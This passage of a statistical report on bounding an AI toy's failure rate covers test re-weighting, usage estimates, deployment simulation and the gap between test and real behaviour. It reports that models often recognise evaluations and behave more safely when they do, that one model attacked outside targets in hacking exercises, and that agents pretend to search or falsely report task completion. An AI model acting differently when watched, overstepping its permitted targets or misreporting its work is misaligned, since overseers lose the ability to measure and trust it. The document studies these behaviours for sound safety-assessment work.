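For the toy, the result is 0.2/20 × 3.0 = 0.03. The exact calculation gives 0.028, which corresponds to a toy that fails in 14% of provocative conversations and in no others.

Bishop and Povyakalo also explain the loss as a fall in the number of relevant tests. The toy's 600 test conversations give the same bound as 100 in the proportions of real use. Those 100 consist of all 20 conversations on provocation, 72 of those on play and 8 of those on dangerous subjects.

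An older formula adds up u²/n over all kinds of use and multiplies the sum by 3.0. It can give a bound that is far too low. In the main example it gives 0.002 when the correct bound is 0.040, and for the toy it gives 0.009 instead of 0.028.

### Choosing extra tests

Testers can also use the bound to see which tests would help most. Another 100 clean conversations on provocation would make 120 in all and bring the toy's bound back to 0.2/120 × 3.0 = 0.005. At ten minutes each, they would take about 17 hours. If the testers kept testing in the original proportions, they would need 3,000 more clean conversations, or 500 hours, to reach the same bound.

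Bishop and Povyakalo's example has five kinds of demand and 3,000 tests, of which only six cover the rarest kind. The bound is 0.001 if the test proportions match real use. If the rarest kind is 10 percentage points more common than expected, the bound rises to 0.040. Adding 300 tests of that kind reduces it to 0.0022, and adding 300 of each kind returns it to 0.001.

An assessor who knows nothing about the shares could test each kind of use enough to support the bound for that kind alone. For the toy, this would take about 600 clean tests of each kind, or 1,800 in total, and the bound of 0.005 would then hold for any mixture of the three. With 30 kinds, the total would be 18,000.

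Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had earlier looked for test mixes that would protect a program against any change in how people used it. He found that testers can do this for simple programs by testing each branch of the code in proportion to its length. His calculation assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and it needs an estimate of how many faults remain. Neither the assumption nor the estimate has an obvious equivalent for a language model, because its behaviour does not come from separate lines of code.

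### Kinds of use that nobody tested

If a kind of use has no tests, the data put no limit on its failure rate. In Bishop and Povyakalo's calculation, that kind of use takes up none of the budget, so its failure rate can be as high as 1 and its entire share of use counts towards the bound.

Suppose that 1% of conversations with the toy are in a language that nobody tested, and that the rest follow the earlier mix, with ordinary play reduced to 89%. The bound becomes

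0.01 + (0.89/500 × 3.0) ≈ 0.015

which is almost three times the bound without the untested language. More tests in English could bring it close to 0.01 but never below.

The toy probably does not fail in every conversation in that language. A Bayesian network would give a less extreme answer, but it would come from the prior. A uniform prior gives the untested language a mean failure rate of 0.5, which adds 0.005 to the overall mean and 25 harms a year from 5,000 toys. An assessor could defend a lower figure by arguing that the toy behaves similarly in both languages. That would be a judgement about language models in general, because the toy's own tests give no evidence for it.

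*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that forecasts of rare failures based on the highest-risk test prompts have the same weakness. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which results on questions that come with the relevant text do not carry over to questions where the system must find the text itself.

### Estimating the shares from chat logs

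To re-weight test results, an assessor needs data on how people use the product, but most published safety tests do not use any. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, and found that 79% reported mainly pass or fail rates and 68% tested only single exchanges. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) observes that averaging test scenarios equally rarely matches how people use a model, and recommends publishing scores weighted by use.

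Yu and colleagues propose a simple calculation:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, serves only as an illustration of the method. Its refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

Two of the four results in the main text do not match the numbers given with them. For violence and extremism, the paper gives a refusal rate of 0.806, a share of 0.0079 and a result of 0.0115, but (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015. For sexual content, it gives a refusal rate of 0.848, a share of 0.0593 and a result of 0.0012, but (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.0090.

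The paper's appendix gives the refusal rates the other way round, with 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which explains the discrepancy. The main text seems to have swapped the refusal rates and the results between the two categories, but not the shares. The next table uses the appendix's refusal rates.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Recomputed frequency | Frequency in the main text |
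|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 0.0012 |

Sexual content is therefore about ten times as frequent as violence, but the main text reverses the two. A developer who relied on the main text might work on the wrong problem first. Yu and colleagues' general conclusion still holds after the correction, because the estimated frequencies of categories with similar refusal rates differ by a factor of up to 1,000.

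The calculation also relies on the network having no arrow from setting to failure, which means it assumes that the model refuses real queries about sex as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts on the subject. A language model generated most of those prompts, with human review, and people's real queries may be milder or more ambiguous. The calculation counts every answer short of a clear refusal as a failure. It also leaves out failures that follow harmless queries, such as a toy bringing up sex during a conversation about bedtime. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample, and say they aim to show rough magnitudes rather than precise risks.

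Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much the choice of conversations matters by having new OpenAI models answer real users' messages. Their forecasts of misbehaviour rates were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. In their study of GPT-5.4, the change in usage since the previous model would alone have caused an error of a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. These errors are modest, but they come from successive versions of one chatbot with much the same users, so they are little guide to the error from testing a child's toy on adults' chat logs.

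If there are no suitable logs, surveys can partly replace them. In a second example, on teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health, Yu and colleagues use a US health survey to estimate how often each problem comes up. But the usage mix consists of each group's share of demands, which can differ from its share of people in a survey. If 5% of children like to provoke the toy and they talk to it four times as often as other children, they account for 17% of all conversations. Such children may also be more easily harmed, in which case even the correct shares would understate the harm.

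A small sample of real conversations would help the toy's assessor more. Suppose volunteer families record 50 conversations, and 4 involve provocation. The observed share is 8%, and the 95% upper bound on the true share is about 17%. The largest ratio of use to tests is then about 5.2, and the bound on the toy's failure rate is about 0.026. Confidence in this last bound is at least 90%, because it combines two bounds that each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

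In a Bayesian network, the shares need a prior too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) argues that a single prior for the shares is rarely defensible when the log is small, and uses a whole set of priors instead. In the standard version of this method, if m of M recorded demands are of one kind, the estimated share lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

where s is the weight of the prior in imaginary demands. With s set to 2, the 50 recordings give an estimated share of provocation between 7.7% and 11.5%. The range shows only how much the estimate depends on the prior. It does not include the luck of which 50 conversations the families recorded, so its top is well below 17%.

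Recordings can also put an upper bound on the share of use that nobody tested. If 300 recorded conversations all belonged to kinds that the testers had covered, then by the rule of three we could be 95% confident that untested kinds make up less than 1% of conversations. This assumes that the recorded families are typical, which is doubtful, since parents who agree to a recording may supervise their children more closely than most.

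## When the system behaves differently because it is being tested

Re-weighting by subject cannot correct for a toy that responds differently to the same words in a laboratory and in a home. Evaluation awareness could cause this difference, because a model that detects a test may respond more or less cautiously than usual.

Recognising a test does no damage unless the model also acts on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Suppose a model never mistakes real use for a test, and the tests otherwise resemble use. If it recognises a share a of test conversations, and recognition prevents a share c of the failures that would have occurred in them, then

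test-to-use gap = 1 / (1 − a × c)

A model that recognises 99% of tests and avoids a fifth of its failures in those tests has a gap of 1.25. If it avoids all its failures in those tests, the gap is 100. If it recognises only half the tests and avoids all its failures in those, the gap is 2. Recognising a test can also make failures more frequent, in which case c is negative and the gap is below 1.

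### How often models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first papers to systematically measure how well models distinguish test transcripts from real ones. It used 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

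A year later, GPT-5.2 could recognise ordinary tests almost perfectly. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 taking standard tests or talking to ChatGPT users, then asked separate copies of the model to identify the tests. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A script in which an adult pretends to be a six-year-old might be harder to spot, but nobody has published such a measurement for a toy.

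These percentages measure what a model can recognise when asked, and unprompted recognition is less common. In 1.2% of samples from one group of misbehaviour tests and 26.8% from another, GPT-5.2 stated that it was undergoing such a test in its reasoning, the text it writes before answering. In real conversations the figure was 0.018%.

Stated awareness of being tested is more common in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found stated awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because awareness was so common and testing lasted only a few days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

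Anthropic measures awareness from a model's internal activity as well as from its text. According to cheema, in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This measure is closer to what an assessor needs than stated awareness is. But the choice might be trivial, and cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

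A toy may run on another company's model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that the lab Neo Research had found models able to recognise tests, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. An assessor who does not know which model a toy uses can no longer assume that the model is too weak to notice a test.

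### What recognition does to behaviour

The evidence on this is thinner and mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut they were not supposed to take. In some runs, an extra line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut, from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

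If the line worked only by revealing the test, then recognising the test prevented about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's failures. In that case, a test that the model always recognised would understate its failure rate about fivefold. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Still, the experiment shows that a gap measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

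Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the failure rate. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes having opposite effects. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

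The two results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line revealed both that there was a test and what it was for. If so, an assessor should worry less about whether the toy can detect a test than about whether it can infer that the test concerns safety. Including a question about where the knives are makes this easy to infer.

A model may also take more risks in a test because it believes nothing there is real. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises whose instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions. These 60 runs are therefore uncertain evidence about what Astra would do on a real network.

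### A variable for safe behaviour under test

In the worst case, the toy passes every test whatever its failure rate in use. An assessor can represent this possibility with a yes-or-no variable that has an arrow to the test results. If the answer is no, the results depend on the toy's failure rate as before.

Suppose the assessor gives the hypothesis a prior probability of 5%. This could come from three invented judgements: a 50% chance that the toy's model recognises the tests, a 20% chance that it acts on this if it does, and a 50% chance that acting on it removes every failure (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). Bayes' theorem then gives, after a clean record,

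P(hypothesis | clean) = 0.05 / [0.05 + 0.95 × P(clean | ordinary toy)]

where an ordinary toy is one for which the hypothesis is false. Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, an ordinary toy passes 600 tests with probability 1/601, which is the average of (1 − p)^600 over all values of p. The result is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/601) ≈ 0.97

The hypothesis has gone from unlikely to almost certain because the toy passed every test.

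A second assessor puts half the prior weight for an ordinary toy on a failure rate of exactly 0.001 and spreads the rest uniformly. The probability of a clean record is then 0.5 × 0.549 + 0.5/601, or about 0.275, and the hypothesis rises only to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.275) ≈ 0.16

The next table adds a third assessor, who puts half the weight on a failure rate of one in a million.

| Clean tests | Uniform prior | Half the weight on 1 in 1,000 | Half the weight on 1 in a million |
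|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 76% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 600 | 97% | 16% | 9.5% |
| 6,000 | 99.7% | 98% | 9.6% |

The probability of the hypothesis never falls in any column as clean tests accumulate, because the hypothesis makes a clean record certain and no rival hypothesis can make one more likely. It hardly rises in the last column, because a nearly perfect toy would also pass almost every time.

The hypothesis affects the harm count through the failure rate in use, which the assessor must estimate separately, since under the hypothesis the tests contain no information about it. Suppose that a toy of this kind would fail in 1 of every 100 real conversations. For the second assessor, the mean failure rate is then

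0.16 × 0.01 + 0.84 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0024

With 5,000 toys in use, the expected number of harms is about 12 a year, compared with 5 if the assessor leaves out the hypothesis. For the assessor with the uniform prior, the expected number is about 49 a year, compared with 8.

The upper bound is affected more. With a prior of 5%, even one clean test raises the probability of the hypothesis above 5%, so no number of clean tests can give any of these assessors 95% confidence that the failure rate in use is below 1 in 100. Doubt about whether the tests were independent had much the same effect on confidence earlier, because in both cases a long clean record is also what we would expect if the tests revealed little about the failure rate in use.

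### Is the 97% an artefact?

One objection is that the 97% reflects the uniform prior and has little to do with the toy. Under that prior, a toy that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested would almost certainly fail at least one of 600 tests. Passing them all therefore counts as strong evidence that the toy behaves differently when tested, but largely because the prior made any other explanation so unlikely.

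This objection is right about the number, and nobody should report 97% as the probability that a toy behaves differently under test. But the objection also applies to the upper bound of 0.005, which comes from the same uniform prior. An assessor is inconsistent if they accept that prior when it yields a bound but reject it when it makes the bound untrustworthy.

A better approach is for the assessor to estimate directly, before testing starts, the probability that an ordinary toy would pass all 600 tests. The update depends only on that number, so this step doesn't require choosing a distribution. The less likely an ordinary toy is to pass, the more a clean record raises the probability of the hypothesis. If the estimate is 50%, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 5% to about 10%. If it is 10%, the probability rises to 34%, and if it is 1%, to 84%. Given the published tests of AI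 toys, 50% seems high for an unknown manufacturer.

### Evidence that can lower the probability

A failure in the tests would refute the hypothesis, which could, oddly, lower the expected harm. If the second assessor's toy had failed one of its 600 tests, the expected harm count would fall from about 12 a year to 5, because the failure would show that the tests can detect something. In practice that drop is too reassuring. The assessor would also need to give some probability to a milder hypothesis, that the toy fails less often under test, which one failure would not refute.

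Clean conversations from real use can lower the probability of the hypothesis, which clean tests cannot do, because the hypothesis allows failures in real use. If the toy would fail in 1 of 100 real conversations under the hypothesis and 1 of 1,000 otherwise, the chance of no failures in 300 recorded family conversations is 5% under the hypothesis and 74% otherwise. A record of 300 clean conversations would therefore cut the second assessor's probability from 16% to about 1%, while 50 would cut it only to 11%. The recordings must come from families using the toy as they normally would, without a tester's questions.

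A more direct way to test the hypothesis is to run the same prompts with and without signs of a test and compare the failure rates. Adding signs would be useless for the invented toy, which already had no failures in testing. Removing them could help. The testers could replace an adult's neat questions with recordings of children asking about the same things. If the toy then began to fail, the original tests had missed something, but the experiment would not show whether the toy failed because it no longer recognized a test or because the wording had changed.

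Researchers with access to a model's internals can interfere with its ability to recognise a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then stated less often that it was in a test, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them, although suppressing the features could also have worsened its behaviour in other ways.

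Developers sometimes discard the affected results. Anthropic declined to publish full scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios because the model recognised them so often that the company did not trust the results to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). This avoids a misleading number but leaves the assessor with none for those scenarios.

### Replaying real conversations

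The alternative is to build tests that the model cannot tell from real use. In a method they call "deployment simulation", Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. An unreleased OpenAI model then writes the next reply. Another model grades that reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

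They tried this on four ChatGPT models released between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. Some categories concern content, such as sexual material or help with self-harm, and others concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate for previous model | Forecast | Rate after release | Rate after release ÷ forecast |
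|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and that the median error across all the models was a factor of 1.5. The forecast for "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. The paper says that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

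The main alternative to deployment simulation was a set of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted 7 (54%). The lead was much narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right on 20 of 27 and the prompts on 16.

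The test results for extremism closely resemble the toy's clean record. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer on the subject in response to the difficult prompts. In real conversations, the rate of such answers per 100,000 was 0.1 for the first model, 2.0 for the second, 0.8 for the third and 4.6 for the fourth. Each rate is probably based on only a few cases, but the test results showed no change between models.

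### No overall gain over last period's rate

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast can score well on this measure just by getting their order right. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from the previous model.

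Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts would beat last period's rates. In the formal comparison, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how much probability a forecast gave to what happened, was no better (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a developer most needs a forecast.

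An assessor of a new toy has no previous rate to use, so the comparison with ordinary tests matters more. In that comparison, the simulation gave better estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not call this result confirmatory, since they had corrected an error in the competing estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the data they used to check it. The evidence is fairly modest, but the simulation seems to estimate rates better than difficult prompts do.

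### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users changed what they asked, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. This gives a middle rate between the forecast and the actual rate:

actual / forecast = (actual / middle) × (middle / forecast)

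The first factor is the error from the environment, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same on both sides. The second is the error from the shift in usage. If one is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software that served real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. As the previous section noted, the shift in usage alone would have caused much smaller errors. In the causal diagram, the direct arrow from setting to failure accounted for more of the error than the path through the kind of conversation, and re-weighting would not have corrected for that direct effect.

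These errors are unlikely to have arisen because the system recognised the test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. A test can therefore look like real use and still give a wrong rate because of a technical difference that nobody noticed.

Disguising tests as real use works less well for agents that use tools. For coding work inside OpenAI, another language model had to imitate the responses of files, programs and websites. According to OpenAI, Astra stated that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original work. Other models did the original work, so part of the difference may be that Astra mentions tests more readily.

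In the simulation, Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor. OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained the improvement. Among tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%, which suggests that stated awareness was not the cause. This comparison cannot rule out unstated awareness.

### A version with public data

Few assessors can obtain a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. As noted earlier, the average error was larger (a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75). In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%.

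Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. It is surprising that WildChat predicts anything about models released years later. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and of those sampled, about two-thirds have at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting.

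According to Sheahan and Carroll, errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as falsely reporting that a task is complete, as in the other categories. They also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures cannot both be ordinary averages of the same errors. Larger errors in these categories are plausible because WildChat contains hardly any agent work, but an assessor should not use 37 as a correction factor.

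Public records of real use can also replace the forecast. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, partly from a public dataset, and found serious misreporting of success in around 2% of them. No comparable public collection of children's conversations with toys appears to exist, and parents would have good reasons to object to one.

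### A measured prior for the test-to-use gap

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 provide measured ratios of the rate in use to the rate under test, which the network has lacked so far. Across the 20 categories, the actual rate was higher than the forecast in 12, lower in 7 and equal in 1. The median ratio was 1.2 and the mean 2.4.

An assessor could use these 20 ratios as a prior for the toy's gap, treating each as equally likely. The mean ratio is the one to use if the gap does not depend on the failure rate, because the expected harm count is a product. With the uniform prior, the expected number of harms from 5,000 toys rises from about 8 a year to 20.

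A 95% upper bound is much harder to obtain from so few ratios. If the toy's gap were another draw from the same source, the chance that it would exceed all 20 would be 1 in 21, or slightly under 5%. The bound on the gap is therefore the largest observed ratio, 21, which raises the toy's bound from 0.005 to about 0.10, or roughly 500 harms a year. This combined bound again has at least 90% confidence. The factor of 20 that Hunte and colleagues chose for "poor" testing is close to the largest observed ratio and about eight times the average.

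One unusual category strongly affects these results. An assessor might reasonably exclude calculator hacking and the other forms of dishonesty, because a soft toy that tells a child how to light a match is failing in a different way. The 11 content categories alone have a mean ratio of 1.6 and a maximum of 3.5, which lowers the expected harm count from 20 a year to about 14. But with only 11 ratios, the chance that the next one exceeds them all is 1 in 12, so they cannot support a 95% bound without an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

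### From a chatbot to a toy

All of these ratios come from one company's chatbot, and a toy's gap between testing and real use may well be different. The replayed conversations came from real users of almost the same product, whereas the toy's testers wrote scripts, so their results should be further from real use even if nothing else differed. ChatGPT's users also mostly type, while children speak to the toy, which may mishear them.

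The units also differ. Williams and colleagues graded one reply per conversation and found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies, but the safeguards of real toys have weakened over long conversations. A ratio of per-reply rates might therefore leave out the part of the gap that matters most for a toy that a child talks to for an hour.

The toy may be easier to test in one respect, because a tester who buys it from a shop talks to the real service, whereas OpenAI's largest errors came from software that imitated the real service imperfectly. That source of error would be small until the manufacturer changed the software. A prior that included OpenAI's environment errors could therefore make the gap too wide, while the lack of children and long conversations would make it too narrow. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

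A manufacturer could apply the method to its own product. Suppose 50 volunteer families record one conversation each, with 20 remarks by the child in each recording. Cutting the recordings off after each of these remarks gives 1,000 real conversation openings, and the toy's current model could write the next reply to each. If replies within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 openings would be equivalent to about 95 independent ones, enough to bound the failure rate per reply at about 3% if none failed. This bound is weak, but it would be based on children's own words, and the model's input would contain few signs that nobody was listening to its replies.

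## When nobody knows how many copies are in use

Most of the earlier harm counts assumed 5,000 toys, the bottom of the invented range. If 500,000 are in use, those counts are a hundred times too low, even though the toy is the same. How much this matters depends on what the assessor has to decide.

### What the number of toys changes

The 600 clean tests give an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.005 harms per toy per year, however many toys are in use (N). At that bound, the expected number of harms is 0.005 times N, which ranges from 25 a year for 5,000 toys to 2,500 a year for 500,000.

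Some decisions depend instead on whether anyone at all will be hurt. If each toy independently causes harm in a year with probability h, then

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − h)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N × h)

The same formula works if we count uses instead of toys. If each of a million uses has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the expected number of harms is 1, but the probability of at least one is only 63%. There is a 37% chance of no harm and a 26% chance of two or more harms.

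| Harms per toy per year | Toys in use | Expected harms a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.005 | 5,000 | 25 | almost 100% |
| 0.005 | 500,000 | 2,500 | almost 100% |

The chance of at least one harm depends heavily on N, the number of toys in use, when the toy is very safe. If the toy's harm rate is at the upper bound, somebody will almost certainly be hurt at either volume, so this probability doesn't distinguish 25 harms from 2,500.

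A regulator can sometimes decide on a recall without knowing N, even when N is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a refund costs $30 per toy and the regulator values preventing one harm at $20,000. A recall that prevents a year of use is then worthwhile if the harm rate exceeds 30/20,000, or 0.0015 per toy. N cancels out because total refunds and expected harms are both proportional to it. The mean harm rate under the uniform prior is 0.0017, so the recall is just worthwhile for any N.

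N no longer cancels when a recall has fixed costs. If publicity and staff cost another $100,000, that adds $20 per toy when 5,000 are in use but only 20 cents when 500,000 are. The harm rate at which a recall pays for itself rises to 0.0025 with 5,000 toys in use and stays at about 0.0015 with 500,000. N also matters to a regulator deciding which of 50 products to investigate first, because a product with a hundred times as many users could cause a hundred times as much harm.

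A Bayesian network needs a probability distribution for N, and the range alone does not determine one. If every number between 5,000 and 500,000 is equally likely, the mean is 252,500 toys. If every doubling is equally likely, so that 5,000 to 10,000 has the same probability as 200,000 to 400,000, the mean is about 107,000. With the same test results, the expected harm count is about 420 a year under the first assumption and 180 under the second.

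### Why injury counts cannot reveal the number of toys

Suppose three families report an injury in a year. There could be 5,000 toys in use, each with a 6 in 10,000 chance of causing a reported injury that year, or 500,000 toys, each with a 6 in a million chance. The expected number of reports is three in both cases. The probability of exactly three reports is 22.41% in the first case and 22.40% in the second, so the reports barely change the prior odds between the two.

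In principle, an assessor could use many years of counts to estimate both N, the number of toys in use, and p, the probability that a toy causes a reported injury. The yearly count has mean N × p and variance N × p × (1 − p). Dividing the variance by the mean gives 1 − p, and the assessor could then calculate N from p and the mean. But when p is 0.0006, the variance is only 0.06% smaller than the mean.

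Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1940s. Schneider, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2018), in *Posterior consistency for n in the binomial (n, p) problem*, explain that N and p become indistinguishable as N grows and p shrinks while their product stays fixed. They cite a result for one standard estimator of N, whose typical error, as a fraction of N, is about

2 / (p × √number of counts)

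With 5,000 toys and p at 0.0006, estimating N to within about 50% would take more than 40 million yearly counts. Even then, ordinary variation, such as extra injuries after Christmas, would obscure the signal.

The other option is to add information through a prior. Raftery (1987), in *Inference for the Binomial N parameter*, an early version of his 1988 article, describes an application very close to the toy problem, in which a company counts the appliances that come in for repair each week and wants to know how many are in its area. He gives N a prior proportional to 1/N and p a uniform prior. After a single count of x, the posterior is

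P(N | x) = x / [N × (N + 1)], for N of at least x

and its median is about 2x. Three reported injuries would therefore suggest about six toys, with a probability of only 0.06% that there are 5,000 or more. This estimate is absurd for a toy on general sale, and the uniform prior on p is to blame. It treats a 50% chance that a toy causes a reported injury as perfectly ordinary.

The same posterior has an infinite mean because its probabilities fall too slowly as N increases. An assessor who multiplied that mean by a fixed harm rate would get an infinite expected harm count from three injuries. Kahn pointed out in 1987 that the prior determines how quickly the posterior falls for large N in any Bayesian analysis of this problem. He recommended restating the problem in terms of p and the expected count, N × p.

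Raftery accepts the point about large values but replies that the data still influence the rest of the posterior. In his examples, the same prior leads to very different population estimates when the counts of animals differ. His reply is fair for wildlife surveys, where observers see a sizeable share of the animals, although his 80% interval for the number of waterbuck in one survey still runs from 80 to 598. Injury reports involve a far smaller share of toys, so they give much less information about the total.

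He also adopts something close to Kahn's suggestion, because wildlife officials often have a better idea of how many animals they will see on a given day than of how many live in the park. Similarly, a product regulator might know how many injury reports a typical toy generates in a year without knowing how many of those toys are in use.

Tang, Sindler and Shirven (1987), in *Bayesian Estimation of n in a Binomial Distribution*, wanted to help a navy estimate how many ships were in an area from the number it had detected. They show how much the estimate can depend on confidence in p, the probability of detecting each ship. In one example, the navy detects ten ships and its best guess is that it detects 20% of them. The most probable total is 29 or 30 if the navy is unsure of that guess, and 47 or 48 if it is confident. Xu, Sun and He (2013) note that earlier studies had found estimates of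 population size sensitive to the prior, especially when the chance of detecting each member is small.

### What a lack of reports implies

The assessor of the invented toy has no injury reports at all. What this implies depends on the reporting probability. If it is 1%, the value tried earlier for the kettle, then

expected reports = N × harm rate per toy × 0.01

P(no reports) = e^(−expected reports)

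At the upper bound of 0.005 harms per toy, 5,000 toys would produce an average of 0.25 reports a year, and the chance of no reports would be 78%. With 500,000 toys, the average would be 25 reports, and the chance of no reports would be about one in 70 billion.

Suppose the assessor considers both volumes equally likely. A toy at the upper bound would then have a 39% chance of generating no reports, the average of 78% and almost zero. A harmless toy would certainly generate none. The lack of reports is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely with a harmless toy as with one at the upper bound, so it is weak evidence of safety.

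The evidence affects the estimate of how many copies are in use, too. In the next table, the assessor also starts with even odds on whether the toy is harmless or at the upper bound.

| Possibility | Before | Chance of no reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 5,000 toys | 25% | 100% | 36% |
| Harmless, 500,000 toys | 25% | 100% | 36% |
| At the bound, 5,000 toys | 25% | 78% | 28% |
| At the bound, 500,000 toys | 25% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

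The probability that the toy's harm rate is at the upper bound falls from 50% to 28%, while the probability that only 5,000 toys are in use rises from 50% to 64%. Poor sales thus partly explain the lack of reports. In a Bayesian network, entering zero reports makes N and the harm rate dependent, even if their priors were independent. If the assessor later learned that 500,000 toys were in use, the probability that the harm rate was at the bound would drop to almost zero.

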